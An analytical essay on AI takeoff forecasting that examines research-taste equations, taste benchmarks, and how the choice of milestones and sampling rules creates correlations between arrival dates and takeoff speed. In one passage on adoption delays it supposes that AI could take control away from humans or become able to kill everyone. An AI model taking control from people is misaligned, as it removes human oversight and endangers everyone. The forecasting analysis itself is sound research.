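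The calculation starts with effective compute, E, which determines the share of coding tasks that AI can do. As E rises, the share follows an S-shaped curve. The curve levels off at 105% by default, because one with a ceiling of 100% would never reach full automation. METR finds the 105% figure somewhat arbitrary.

Human coders then concentrate on the remaining tasks. Extra work on some tasks only slightly makes up for a shortage on others, so automating a share f of tasks multiplies coding labour by at most 1/(1 − f)^1.5. At 90% automation, the limit is a factor of 32. Adding workers in parallel brings diminishing returns, so the model takes roughly the square root of this factor, which gives about 5.6.

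Coding labour and chips together determine experiment throughput, X, which is how much experimental work the company gets through in a given time:

X = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

L is coding labour after the penalty for parallel work. K is experiment compute after a similar penalty, under which ten times as many chips count as about 4.5 times as many. The weight α sets how much L and K each matter, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is about −0.155 and we weight L and K equally for simplicity, multiplying L by 5.6 multiplies X by 2.2.

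Because ρ is negative, throughput has a ceiling when the number of chips is fixed. With equal weights, even unlimited coding labour would raise throughput only about 90-fold. The modellers are very unsure about this ceiling, with a 90% interval of 2-fold to 201-fold.

METR's simpler model has no such ceiling, because it multiplies labour and compute together. When Thomas Kwa, who built it, asked Lifland why the AI Futures Project hadn't done the same, Lifland objected that unlimited compute would then produce unlimited progress even with a fixed staff. Kwa finds that less implausible than Lifland does, and he expects the choice to make little difference because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the relevant period.

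Research effort, R, is throughput multiplied by the company's average research taste, T:

R = T × X

If AI's judgement has raised average taste by 12%, research effort in the example is 2.5 times what it would be without AI. That effort improves software efficiency, S, and better software raises effective compute:

dS/dt = R × S^(1−β)

E = C × S

β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, as in the growth law for software, and C is training compute. With a higher E, AI can do more of the coding and has better taste, and the calculation repeats.

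### How AI's taste enters before and after the Automated Coder

The model measures research taste relative to the median human researcher, who has a taste of 1. In the December version, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, had a taste of 3.7, meaning they got 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. Each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5.

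As effective compute grows, AI moves up the same scale. The taste slope is how many standard deviations it gains for a given proportional increase in effective compute. As AI improves, it replaces the researchers whose taste is worse than its own, and T is the average taste across the company. The table shows our calculation of how this changes T, assuming the researchers' taste follows the model's bell curve.

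| AI's taste on the human scale | Increase in the company's average taste |
|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation below the median | 2% |
| Median | 12% |
| 1 standard deviation above | 46% |
| 2 standard deviations above | 114% |
| Top researcher (3.1 above) | 238% |

AI with below-average taste hardly speeds up research, because it replaces only the weakest researchers. Once its taste is better than almost everyone's, each further standard deviation of taste makes the whole company about 50% more productive. In a run with Kokotajlo's December 2025 settings, AI matched the median researcher's taste in May 2030, when it was already making coding about ten times faster. By then, its taste would have added only about 12% to research effort.

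Taste links the two forecasts, though the slope accounts for less of the link than we might expect. The model takes the taste of an Automated Coder (AC) as a separate input, then uses the slope to calculate AI's taste before and after that point. Raising only the slope therefore makes AI's taste worse before the AC and better afterwards, so the AC arrives very slightly later and takeoff is shorter. Raising the AC's own taste makes the AC arrive a little earlier and shortens takeoff a lot.

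Steep slopes and early arrival tend to occur together in the simulations because the forecasters assign a correlation between progress in coding and progress in research taste. A steep slope doesn't by itself produce early arrival.

### When taste alone can sustain acceleration

Let m be the number of times AI's taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. m depends on the slope and on how much better the top researchers are than the median, since a wider human range makes each standard deviation a larger gain in taste.

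Suppose AI now does all the research, and hold chips and coding labour fixed. Throughput is then constant and effective compute rises only with software, so taste is proportional to S^m. Putting this into the equation for software gives a growth rate proportional to:

S^m × S^(−β) = S^(m−β)

If m is greater than β, every improvement in software speeds up the next one. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity. If m is less than β, progress slows unless something else, such as a growing supply of chips, compensates.

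With Lifland's median settings in December 2025, β was 0.315 and m was 0.248. Each doubling of software efficiency meant researchers needed 24% more effort to keep the same pace, but better taste supplied only 19% more. Progress therefore slowed by about 5% with each doubling.

Progress speeds up if we keep Lifland's β but use Kokotajlo's two taste settings from August 2026. Kokotajlo had a slope of 3 instead of Lifland's 2.1, and thought the top researchers were 4 times as good as the median instead of 3.7 times. These settings raise m to about 0.375. With every doubling, better taste then adds 30% more effort when only 24% is needed to keep a steady pace, so progress speeds up by about 4%.

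Software has to double several times for taste to double once. Each doubling of taste takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the last.

| | m = 0.248 | m = 0.375 |
|---|---|---|
| Software doublings needed to double taste | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Length of each taste doubling relative to the last | 1.21 | 0.89 |
| Time for five taste doublings if the first takes six months | 3.8 years | 2.0 years |

The last row understates the difference, because the first doubling would also be quicker with the higher m. Runs with m just above and just below β look almost the same for the first few doublings. This formula also limits how sharply taste can accelerate progress, because each doubling takes at least half as long as the one before, however large m is. In full simulations, AI's taste eventually approaches a maximum, which prevents the endless acceleration that the equations would otherwise allow.

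### Which inputs move which forecast

Kwa also listed the inputs that mattered most in the original version of the model, separately for the AC's date and for the time from AC to artificial superintelligence (ASI). The first two columns of the table follow his lists. The third contains inputs that he listed under takeoff but that, judging from the equations, also affect research before the AC.

| Mainly the AC's date | Mainly the time from AC to ASI | Both |
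|---|---|---|
| How much easier each doubling of the time horizon gets | Taste slope | Taste of an AC |
| Current doubling time of the horizon | Gap in taste between median and top researchers | Slowdown from having a tenth as much experiment compute |
| Horizon an AC needs | Progress needed beyond the Superhuman AI Researcher to match top experts in other fields | Fastest possible research with unlimited coding labour |
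| | Growth rate of software efficiency in 2024 | |

Like Lifland, Kwa found takeoff especially sensitive to the slope. Several other inputs could each lengthen the time from AC to ASI to more than six and a half years.

The past growth of software belongs in the middle column because it has little effect on when the AC arrives but does affect the takeoff that follows. The original model estimates the effective compute an AC needs by extending the observed trend in time horizons. If software was improving faster in 2024 than we thought, effective compute was also growing faster while time horizons rose, so each doubling of the horizon must have required more of it. The AC then needs more effective compute too, which largely cancels the effect of faster software growth on its arrival date. After the AC, no time-horizon trend remains to cancel the change.

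The inputs in the third column affect both periods, but unequally. If unlimited coding labour could speed up research only twofold, automating coding would help little before the AC, and takeoff would have to rely on better taste and more chips. If the limit were 200-fold, AI coders would make the AC arrive earlier and speed up research much more at the start of takeoff.

### Evidence for the slope

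The AI Futures Project first estimated the slope indirectly, from how quickly AI had moved through the range of human ability on other measures. It also surveyed 12 researchers about how much research taste varies between people. Their answers implied that a standard deviation makes about as much difference near the top of the profession as across the whole upper half, which supports the scale's shape among humans. The project warns against relying on such a small survey, and the answers don't show how fast AI moves up the scale.

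P-Zero Research, an AI evaluation organisation, has since measured part of this directly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested AI models on eight research problems, such as choosing data for training a language model. The model being tested decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The same coding AI implemented the experiments for every participant, which separated taste from programming skill. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. The researchers compared the models with the best attempt on each problem from a group of 24 recruited experts, who worked under the same limits.

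They measured taste by how quickly a participant got results. A model that matched the expert's final score in half the chip time had twice the expert's taste. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. This measure suits the AI Futures Model fairly well, because finishing the same work in half the time on the same hardware amounts to doubling research effort. Doubling the number of chips would less than double research effort in the model, because extra chips bring diminishing returns.

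Taste on this measure had doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, and every 14 months before that. To estimate the slope, Jaffe and Sherburn plotted taste against the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the AI Futures Model, this index rises by a fixed number of points for each tenfold increase in effective compute. They report that under Kokotajlo's settings, taste doubles about every eight points. We calculated the other forecasters' rows below by scaling from his figure.

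| Source | Index points for taste to double |
|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 12 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 10 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 8 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 8 |
| Jaffe and Sherburn, models before December 2025 | 15.7 |
| Jaffe and Sherburn, models since then | 4.6 |

The August settings already reflect P-Zero's preliminary results. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland raised his median slope from 2.1 to 2.3 and his estimate of the top researchers' advantage from 3.7 to 4 because of these results. Halstead also drew on them in choosing 2.69 and 4.35. Kokotajlo left his slope at 3 because it was already the highest of the three. Lifland's changes raise m by about 16%, to 0.29, which is still a little below his December value for β.

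The published trend is steeper than any of these settings. When Jaffe and Sherburn replaced Kokotajlo's eight points with 4.6 in the model, the share of runs with a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for ASI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. The 95% interval around 4.6 runs from 3.1 to 8.8, which includes Kokotajlo's value, and the fast trend covers less than a year of models. If the earlier rate of 15.7 returned, taste would improve more slowly than any of the three forecasters assumes.

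Some weaknesses of the test affect the level of AI's taste more than the slope. For example, the problems were unusually easy to check. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the measured taste of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. If all models lose about half of their measured taste on messier problems, an AC's taste should be lower than the test suggests, but the slope would be the same. With only two models and four problems, this is weak evidence that the slope would stay the same.

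The slope is in more doubt if AI improves faster at running experiments than at choosing problems, which the test didn't measure. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for experts. The other models did no better than chance, within the margin of error. AI can evidently beat experts at one part of taste while doing poorly at another.

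The second test scores models against researchers' opinions, not against how the research turned out. Before the researchers discussed the proposals and the testers filtered out less confident judgements, those opinions agreed only 53% of the time. The test also can't provide a slope, because nearly all the models are at the bottom of its range. Using 4.6 in the AI Futures Model still assumes that the ability to choose good problems improves as fast as the ability to design experiments, and there is little evidence for that yet.

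Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas in 540 solutions that AI models had chosen to submit, and found no component that was new to the research literature. The human experts' solutions had none either, so this doesn't show that the AI models were less inventive. It does mean that the measured slope comes from problems people can solve well by combining and adapting known methods. If progress during takeoff depends on new methods, taste could improve more slowly.

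### Doubts about the scale

Kwa questioned whether the model's scale is meaningful far above the human range. If taste keeps multiplying by 3.7 every three standard deviations, a researcher nine standard deviations above the median would have ideas roughly 50 times as good as the median researcher's. Kwa said he had no idea whether that was true, and a survey of human researchers can't settle the question because no such person has ever existed. The model's upper limit on taste slows this growth at very high levels, but the modellers had to guess the limit.

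He also doubted that a company's taste is the average of its researchers' taste. The best few people set the direction for everyone else, so they probably contribute far more than their share of the staff. In the model, the top 0.3% of researchers supply only about 1% of the total. Lifland's team had planned to try another way of combining researchers' taste but didn't get to it. If the best people matter most, replacing the weaker ones with AI has even less effect than the 12% in the table, and AI's taste has little effect on the AC's date. AI's taste would still have just as large an effect after it overtakes that of the best researchers.

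Kwa also suggests that coding and research taste may be two ends of one range of skills, from small tasks to large ones, which would tie the forecasts more closely together. His model treats early research taste as an extension of the planning that coding requires. If he is right, an AI that can handle all of a company's coding must already be fairly good at planning research, and whatever makes the AC arrive early will also speed up the next stage. The AI Futures Model can represent this only through the correlation its users assign.

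Another objection, from a reader of Kwa's summary, is that people acquire taste by running experiments, and that it goes out of date as a field moves on. During a very fast takeoff, AI researchers would keep entering areas where their experience no longer applied. Increasing effective compute alone might then improve their taste less than the slope predicts, at least until they had run enough new experiments.

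### Waiting for a training run

Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project's model applied every software improvement to AI immediately. It now applies each one at the leading company's next training run, so AI's abilities lag behind researchers' latest discoveries.

Waiting for training runs lengthens a fast takeoff proportionally more than a slow one. Suppose takeoff requires five successive improvements, each followed by a three-month training run, and, as an extreme case, suppose research stops during each run. The runs then lengthen takeoff from 60 months to 75 if the research for each improvement takes a year, and from five months to 20 if it takes a month. The real delay is smaller because researchers keep working with the older model, but it is still proportionally larger in a fast takeoff.

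The delay also changes what happens when m is greater than β. Without it, better taste feeds back into research continuously, and software efficiency in the equations can become infinite on a particular date. With a fixed delay, the AI's taste stays constant until the next model is ready. Software still improves in the meantime, but progress slows because β makes each improvement harder than the last. Successive models can still be much better than their predecessors, but there can't be infinitely many of them in a finite time unless training runs keep getting shorter.

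The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a regulation that would deliberately use the same mechanism. Companies could use an AI for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The proposal notes that this rule would have larger effects if takeoff would otherwise be fast.

The training-run revision should change the AC's date much less than it changes takeoff, because the forecasters base that date on trends in AI that companies have released, and those trends already include training time. Since the model's fastest takeoffs tend to follow early ACs, the revision probably lengthens takeoff most in the model's runs where the AC comes early, which would weaken the link between early arrival and fast takeoff.

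## How the choice of milestones creates correlation

The milestones that forecasters choose to report can also make arrival dates and takeoff durations correlate, even if nothing in the world links early AI with fast progress. The correlation can be positive or negative, depending partly on whether the arrival date marks the end of takeoff or its start.

### Dating arrival at the end of takeoff

In the Full Takeoff Model, the usual arrival date is the date of full automation, which is also when takeoff ends. If S is the date takeoff starts, D is its duration and E is the date it ends, then E = S + D. It follows that:

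Cov(E, D) = Cov(S, D) + Var(D)

Var(D) is positive whenever the duration is uncertain, so the covariance is always higher with the end date than with the start date.

Suppose the start date has a standard deviation of 8 years, the duration has a standard deviation of 6 years, and the two are independent. Cov(S, D) is then zero and Var(D) is 36, so the covariance of the end date with duration is 36. The end date has a variance of 64 + 36 = 100, so its standard deviation is 10 years. Its correlation with duration is therefore 36 / (10 × 6) = 0.6, even though the start date and the duration have no common cause.

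This effect can hide a tendency for later starts to have shorter takeoffs. Even if the start date and the duration had a correlation of −0.5, the end date and the duration would have a correlation of about +0.28.

Davidson's graph of takeoff shows the first year in which AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks on the horizontal axis, and how many years earlier it could automate only 20% of them on the vertical axis. From the model's percentiles, we estimate that among runs in which full automation comes before 2100, the standard deviation is very roughly 15 years for the start of takeoff and 5 years for its duration. If the start and duration were unrelated, the end date and the duration would still have a correlation of about 0.3.

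The model probably also contains a real link. The middle 60% of dates for 20% automation span 29 years, from 2030 to 2059. If the length of takeoff were unrelated to its start date, the equivalent span for full automation would be a little over 30 years. It is actually 38 years, which suggests that runs with a late start also tend to have a slow takeoff.

### Dating arrival at the start

The AI Futures Project usually measures takeoff from the arrival of the Automated Coder (AC). If a forecaster expects artificial superintelligence (ASI) in 2032 and moves the AC from 2029 to 2030, the predicted takeoff shrinks from three years to two. The forecaster may only have adopted a stricter test for what counts as an AC, while still expecting the same AI capabilities at the same dates.

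One test for a milestone is whether a company would rather lose its software engineers than its coding AI. A reader of the AI Futures Project's first update of 2026 asked how anyone would know, since there might never be a moment when the choice was clear.

Suppose the AC's true arrival date has a standard deviation of 3 years, the length of the takeoff from the AC to ASI has a standard deviation of 1.5 years, and the two are independent. Forecasters then get the AC's date wrong by a random amount with a standard deviation of one year, but leave ASI's date unchanged. Each year they add to the AC's date shortens the takeoff by a year, so the correlation between the AC's forecast date and the forecast takeoff length falls from zero to about −0.18.

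In the AI Futures Model, changing the AC's requirements also changes when ASI arrives. The model sets AI's research taste at the moment the AC arrives, so if coding is harder to automate, ASI comes later too. The negative correlation from relabelling therefore matters more when comparing forecasters or definitions than when comparing runs of this model.

In the toy model, the choice of date changes the sign of the correlation within a single set of runs. With the model's four independent inputs, takeoff duration has a correlation of 0.15 with the date of full automation and −0.10 with the date of 20% automation. A wide gap makes takeoff longer but lets AI reach 20% automation much sooner, and for the 20% date this outweighs the effect of uncertainty about speed.

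### Why the same runs give 2.9 years and 4.3 years

In Davidson's main simulation, the median takeoff, measured from 20% to 100% automation, is 2.9 years for tasks in the whole economy and 4.3 years for tasks in AI software and hardware research. Both figures come from the same runs.

The difference arises mostly at the start. In many runs, research tasks are easier to automate than other work, so AI reaches 20% of them first. According to a footnote in the Open Philanthropy edition of the report, AI that can do 20% of tasks in the general economy may already have automated most AI research tasks and greatly accelerated progress. The research figure includes the slow period before this acceleration, which the economy-wide figure leaves out.

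| Tasks | Median date of 20% automation | Median date of 100% automation | Median takeoff in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| General economy | 2038.3 | 2043.3 | 2.9 |
| AI research | 2036.7 | 2042.9 | 4.3 |

Takeoff for research tasks starts 1.6 years earlier and ends only 0.4 years earlier. This would make it 1.2 years longer, close to the actual difference of 1.4 years.

The whole difference between the two rows comes from the choice of tasks. Someone who mistook the rows for two people's forecasts would conclude that the two disagreed, and that the person who expected later automation also expected a faster takeoff.

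Another starting point makes takeoff longer still. *Takeoff speeds update*, which applies newer evidence to Davidson's model, measures "crunch time" from when society wakes up to AI's potential until the economy is fully automated. In Davidson's original runs, the median wake-up date was 2036.6, almost two years before AI could do 20% of tasks in the economy.

### Coders, researchers and experts

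People who agree about every step of AI's development can still report different arrival dates and takeoff durations if they choose different milestones. The table uses an invented path on which the AC arrives in January 2028, the superhuman coder in July 2028, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in January 2029, top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) in January 2030 and ASI in January 2031.

| Milestone used for arrival | Period used for takeoff | Arrival | Takeoff in years |
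|---|---|---|---|
| AC | AC to ASI | January 2028 | 3 |
| Superhuman coder | Superhuman coder to ASI | July 2028 | 2.5 |
| SAR | SAR to ASI | January 2029 | 2 |
| TED-AI | AC to TED-AI | January 2030 | 2 |
| ASI | AC to ASI | January 2031 | 3 |

In the first three rows, takeoff gets shorter by the same amount that arrival gets later. The first and last rows have the same takeoff length, but their arrival dates are three years apart.

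The AC is easy to confuse with the superhuman coder from the AI 2027 forecasts, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* describes the superhuman coder as "somewhat stronger". In December 2025, the AI Futures Model with Lifland's settings put the AC in late 2030 and the superhuman coder at the end of 2031. The gap of about a year is only approximate, because the first date is a median across many runs and the second comes from one run with median inputs. Someone comparing an old takeoff forecast that started from the superhuman coder with a new one that started from the AC could mistake that extra year for a slower takeoff.

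TED-AI covers a wider range of work than a SAR, which might not match the best lawyers or engineers at their own jobs. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027, but they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) uses "superintelligence" for both kinds of AI in *Quickly, There's No Time*. By that definition, superintelligence arrives with the SAR, before what the AI Futures Project would call takeoff to ASI.

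The AI Futures Model takes as an input how much further AI must improve after the SAR to count as TED-AI. Raising this input delays TED-AI but doesn't change the date of the AC or how quickly AI research advances, so the takeoff from AC to TED-AI lengthens by the same amount. Uncertainty about the input therefore makes TED-AI's date correlate positively with takeoff duration.

METR's simpler model treats coding and research taste as one skill, so its date for 99% automation of AI research could stand for the arrival of either the automated coder (AC) or the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). Anyone who adds a separate estimate of the time from that date to superintelligence has to choose between the two, because the time from the AC would include the months or years in which AI's research taste catches up with its coding.

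Lifland's forecasts show how the choice of milestone can change whether faster takeoff goes with earlier or later arrival. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), his median in January 2026 was about 1.5 years later than his model's for the AC but 1.5 years earlier for TED-AI. The time between his two medians was about three years shorter than the time between the model's, so he expected a faster takeoff. He also expected later arrival than the model's forecast if arrival means the AC, but earlier arrival if it means TED-AI.

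### What AI can do and what it actually does

Davidson's milestones are based on what AI is able to do. AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks might not be doing them yet, because organisations need time to adopt it. He considered using economic growth instead, since it is easier to measure, but thought AI might improve explosively while growth responded late or hardly at all.

In the earlier invented timeline, AI could do 20% of tasks in January 2031 and all of them in January 2035. Suppose organisations take three years to deploy AI that can do 20% of tasks.

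| Start of takeoff | End of takeoff | Takeoff in years |
|---|---|---|
| AI could do 20% (2031) | AI could do 100% (2035) | 4 |
| AI does 20% (2034) | AI does 100%, after another three-year delay (2038) | 4 |
| AI does 20% (2034) | AI does 100%, after a one-year delay (2036) | 2 |
| AI does 20% (2034) | AI could do 100% (2035) | 1 |

A constant delay between ability and economic effects moves both milestones by the same amount and leaves takeoff unchanged. Davidson expects delays to slow AI's economic effects, though competition could limit the delays in strategically important fields. He also thinks AI much more capable than people might remove the delays, by speeding up adoption or by taking control away from humans. The delay would then be shorter for the later milestone than for the earlier one, and takeoff in economic effects could be faster than takeoff in ability.

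The last row mixes the two kinds of milestone, starting with an economic effect and ending with an ability. Each extra year of delay makes arrival a year later and takeoff a year shorter. With a five-year delay, AI could do all cognitive tasks a year before it was actually doing 20% of them, so the takeoff would last minus one year. Davidson expects that the time from when AI actually adds $10 trillion a year to the economy to when it is able to kill everyone will be many years shorter than his model predicts, and plausibly negative.

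Measuring takeoff from an economic milestone to an ability milestone matters to governments that wait for large economic effects before preparing for dangerous abilities. But someone who thought both milestones were about ability would mistake slow adoption for rapid technical progress.

Mowshowitz lists several other dates that people might mean when they give a timeline, including when AI first affects the physical world and when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Two forecasters could agree about AI's abilities and still disagree about these dates, because the dates also depend on institutions and on what AI systems try to do.

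### Runs that finish after 2100

Davidson's takeoff durations cover only the runs that reach full automation before 2100, about 89% of the total. A run that reaches 20% automation in 2040 therefore counts even if takeoff lasts 50 years, but one that reaches that level in 2095 counts only if takeoff lasts less than five.

In an example with six equally likely runs, takeoff starts in 2035, 2065 or 2095 and lasts either 3 or 12 years, so the start date and duration are independent. Leaving out the one run that finishes after 2100 changes both correlations.

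| Date compared with duration | Correlation in all six runs | Correlation without the run that ends in 2107 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of takeoff | 0 | −0.33 |
| End of takeoff | 0.18 | −0.14 |

The missing run combines a late start with a slow takeoff, so leaving it out makes late takeoffs look faster than they are.

The cut-off at 2100 matters less for Davidson's graph than you might expect from the table, because the graph's horizontal axis is the date of full automation. The cut-off removes everything to the right of 2100 but doesn't change the durations shown for earlier years. It can still change the overall correlation by removing the latest arrivals. If the horizontal axis were the date of 20% automation instead, the durations for late starts would be biased downward, because the slow takeoffs would be missing from those years.

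Modellers also discard runs that imply today's AI can already do too much, but they have evidence that those runs are wrong. A run that finishes in 2107, by contrast, may be plausible. Modellers could extend the simulation past 2100, or keep the unfinished runs and record a minimum duration for each. For example, a takeoff that started in 2090 and was still going in 2100 lasted at least ten years. They could also report durations only for takeoffs that start by about 2070. In Davidson's main simulation, 99% of the takeoffs that finish before 2100 last 28 years or less, so few that start by 2070 should be cut off.

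### Separating definitions from progress

If forecasters used fixed capability thresholds, they couldn't change a duration by relabelling a milestone. The AI Futures Model could use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put at 161 in August 2026, growing by 15 points a year. A forecaster could give the date at which the index reaches 180 and the time it then takes to reach 210. At August's pace, the climb from 180 to 210 would take two years, so a shorter time would mean that progress had sped up. Forecasters could then compare their answers directly even if they disagreed about what an AC was.

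But a score of 210 on the index is harder to interpret than a milestone such as AI that can replace a company's programmers, so forecasters would still need named milestones to explain what the scores meant. The index could also rise steadily while a skill it measures poorly, such as research taste, improved slowly.

Reporting the dates of several milestones from each run would let readers calculate the time between any two. Separate percentiles for the AC, TED-AI and ASI aren't enough, because they don't show whether the runs with an early AC also have an early ASI. With the dates from each run, a reader could compare the date of the AC with the time from SAR to ASI. The AC date is neither the start nor the end of that period, so the calculation wouldn't create a correlation by itself.

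When we compare two takeoff forecasts, both durations should start from the same level of ability. Lifland did this in a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog. He replaced Kokotajlo's estimate of how quickly research taste improves with his own lower one, kept Kokotajlo's other settings, and found that the time from AC to ASI rose from 1 year to 1.75 years. Because the milestones were the same, the extra nine months came from slower progress between them.

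These remedies might remove only part of the published correlation in Davidson's model. If the start date and the duration were independent, measuring arrival by the start date instead of the end date would remove all of the roughly 0.3 that we estimated. If they had a correlation of 0.5, the same standard deviations would give a correlation of about 0.7 between the duration and the end date, so the change would remove only about 0.2. Davidson's summary shows the relationship as a graph without a correlation coefficient, and we can't work out from the percentiles how much the 2100 cut-off lowers the correlation. Someone would have to recalculate it from the individual runs, including the unfinished ones.

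These changes should barely affect the AI Futures Project's finding that research is more likely to accelerate sharply in runs with an early superhuman coder. That finding depends on the lengths of successive doublings, not on a takeoff duration that shares a milestone with the arrival date. When takeoff is measured in years from AC to ASI, a fixed definition of the AC would probably make the link between early arrival and fast takeoff look stronger, because relabelling the start lowers the correlation. Nobody has published an estimate of how much relabelling lowers it.

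## What the models' joint distributions show

The Full Takeoff Model and the AI Futures Model each produce many runs, and each run has both an arrival date and a takeoff duration. In both models, early arrival tends to go with fast takeoff, partly because the modellers assigned correlations between inputs. *GATE* and the AI 2027 forecasts don't pair dates with durations this way, so we can't calculate a correlation from their published results.

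### Reading a plot of arrival against takeoff

On a scatter plot of arrival against takeoff, each point is one model run, with the arrival date on the horizontal axis and the length of takeoff on the vertical axis. If the points tend to rise towards the right, early arrivals usually come with short takeoffs. The heights of the points near 2035 on the horizontal axis show how long takeoff lasts in runs where full automation arrives around that year.

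Some of the upward slope in Davidson's plot comes from the fixed start date of his runs. They start from the AI of the early 2020s, which was well below 20% automation, so a run that reaches full automation in 2030 can't have a takeoff much longer than seven years, while one that finishes in 2080 could have a takeoff of more than 50. The corner of the plot for early arrival and slow takeoff therefore has to be empty.

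A table of percentiles doesn't show how arrival dates and takeoff speeds move together, because each column is sorted separately. The table below gives results from Davidson's main simulation, published in 2023, for tasks in the general economy. Its dates are long outdated, but it illustrates the problem well.

| Percentile | 20% automation | 100% automation | Years between the two dates | Takeoff duration in years |
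|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 2027.7 | 2029.6 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| 20th | 2030.0 | 2032.7 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 50th | 2038.3 | 2043.3 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| 80th | 2058.8 | 2070.3 | 11.5 | 7.6 |

If each row described a single run, the last two columns would match. They don't, because the run with the 10th-percentile date usually isn't the run with the 10th-percentile takeoff. (The takeoff column also leaves out runs that finish after 2100, which matters most in the lower rows.)

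The top row gives separate 10th percentiles for the date of full automation and the length of takeoff, not a 10% chance of full automation by mid-2029 after a takeoff of under ten months. Of the 10,000 runs, 1,000 reach full automation by mid-2029. About 8,900 runs finish before 2100, and the fastest tenth of those, about 890 runs, have takeoffs of under ten months. The two groups could overlap completely or not at all. If date and duration were unrelated, about 100 runs would be in both, a 1% chance.

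When Davidson sets every input to its best guess, takeoff lasts about five years, while the median across all runs is about three. He attributes roughly one year of the difference to runs with narrower gaps between 20% and full automation, and another year to runs in which AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

### How Davidson drew his inputs

Epoch AI wrote the code for the Full Takeoff Model and ran the 10,000 simulations. Each run drew the compute needed for full automation from Davidson's adjusted version of Cotra's distribution. Davidson gave every other input a conservative value, a best guess and an aggressive value, where aggressive means favouring a fast takeoff. Half the draws fell between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value. Within each half, he used a log-uniform distribution, which makes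 a value between 1 and 10 as likely as one between 10 and 100.

Suppose the two extremes for the gap between partial and full automation were one and eight orders of magnitude, the ends of the range he finds plausible. Half of the draws would then be spread evenly between one and four, and half evenly between four and eight. The median would be four, his best guess, but a gap of 1.2 would be as likely as a gap of 3.8. This method gives a lot of weight to values far from the best guess and none to values outside the range.

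Davidson didn't draw the inputs independently. He lists three correlations as the most important:

- A strong correlation between the growth of investment in different areas of AI. If spending on software research grows quickly, spending on hardware research probably does too.
- A medium correlation between the compute requirement and the gap, in case only full automation needs long-horizon training.
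- A medium correlation between a low compute requirement and fast growth in investment, because spending would be starting from a lower base.

We can use the toy model to see how much correlations like these matter. The table uses the same made-up uncertainties as before, with 0.5 for "medium" and the speed of progress in place of growth in investment.

| Assigned correlations | Resulting correlation between arrival and duration |
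|---|---|
| None | 0.15 |
| High requirement with wide gap, 0.5 | 0.48 |
| Low requirement with fast progress, 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Both, 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Both, 0.25 | 0.39 |

Correlation between areas of investment works differently, by making the overall speed of progress more uncertain. If software, hardware and spending contribute equally to the uncertainty and have pairwise correlations of 0.8, the variance of their total is 2.6 times what it would be if they were independent. A run that is fast in one area is then usually fast in the others, so it tends to have both an early arrival and a short takeoff. If the uncertainty about speed in the toy model came from three such inputs and we made them independent, the correlation in the table's first row would fall from 0.15 to about zero.

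In a footnote to the Open Philanthropy edition of the report, Davidson writes that he thinks he overestimated the correlations between inputs, which would make extreme outcomes too common. He adds that his sampling method has the opposite effect, because no input can go beyond its conservative or aggressive value. These two errors may roughly cancel in the spread of arrival dates and takeoff durations, but not in the correlation between arrival and duration. In the toy model, narrowing every input's range by the same proportion leaves that correlation almost unchanged, whereas halving the assigned correlations between inputs lowers it from 0.60 to 0.39. The correlation between arrival and duration in Davidson's results is therefore probably stronger than he would now endorse.

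### The draws Davidson rejected

Davidson redraws inputs that imply AI could already automate too much, which creates a correlation between the requirement and the gap beyond the one he assigned.

We can estimate its size from the part of the rule that limits AI to 1% of the economy. In his model, the compute needed for 1% automation is one and a half gaps below the full-automation requirement, and it must exceed the largest training run at the time, about 3 × 10^24 operations. The table applies this limit to gaps drawn from one to eight orders of magnitude, as above. It leaves out the assigned correlations and the part of the rule about research.

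| Compute for full automation | Widest gap allowed (orders of magnitude) | Share of draws rejected | Median gap in the remaining draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^36 | 7.7 | 4% | 3.9 |
| 10^33 | 5.7 | 29% | 3.1 |
| 10^31 | 4.3 | 46% | 2.6 |
| 10^29 | 3.0 | 66% | 2.0 |

The rule removes most of the wide gaps, and with them most of the slow takeoffs, when full automation is easy, but it changes little when full automation is hard. As a result, redrawing lowered the median gap across the whole simulation to 3.3 orders of magnitude.

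The strength of the correlation depends on where Davidson set the limits. He had only rough valuations of the AI market from which to estimate what AI could already do. If he had allowed runs in which AI could already do 3% of the economy's tasks, he would have kept more of the early, slow runs and the correlation would have been weaker.

### What Davidson's plots show

Davidson plotted takeoff duration against the date of full automation and, separately, against the compute requirement. He describes the relationship with the compute requirement as strong, but he doesn't give a correlation coefficient for either plot.

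A lower requirement also brings full automation forward, so it moves runs towards the corner of the first plot where arrival is early and takeoff is short. His rerun with a median requirement of 10^31 produced an earlier median arrival and a shorter median takeoff.

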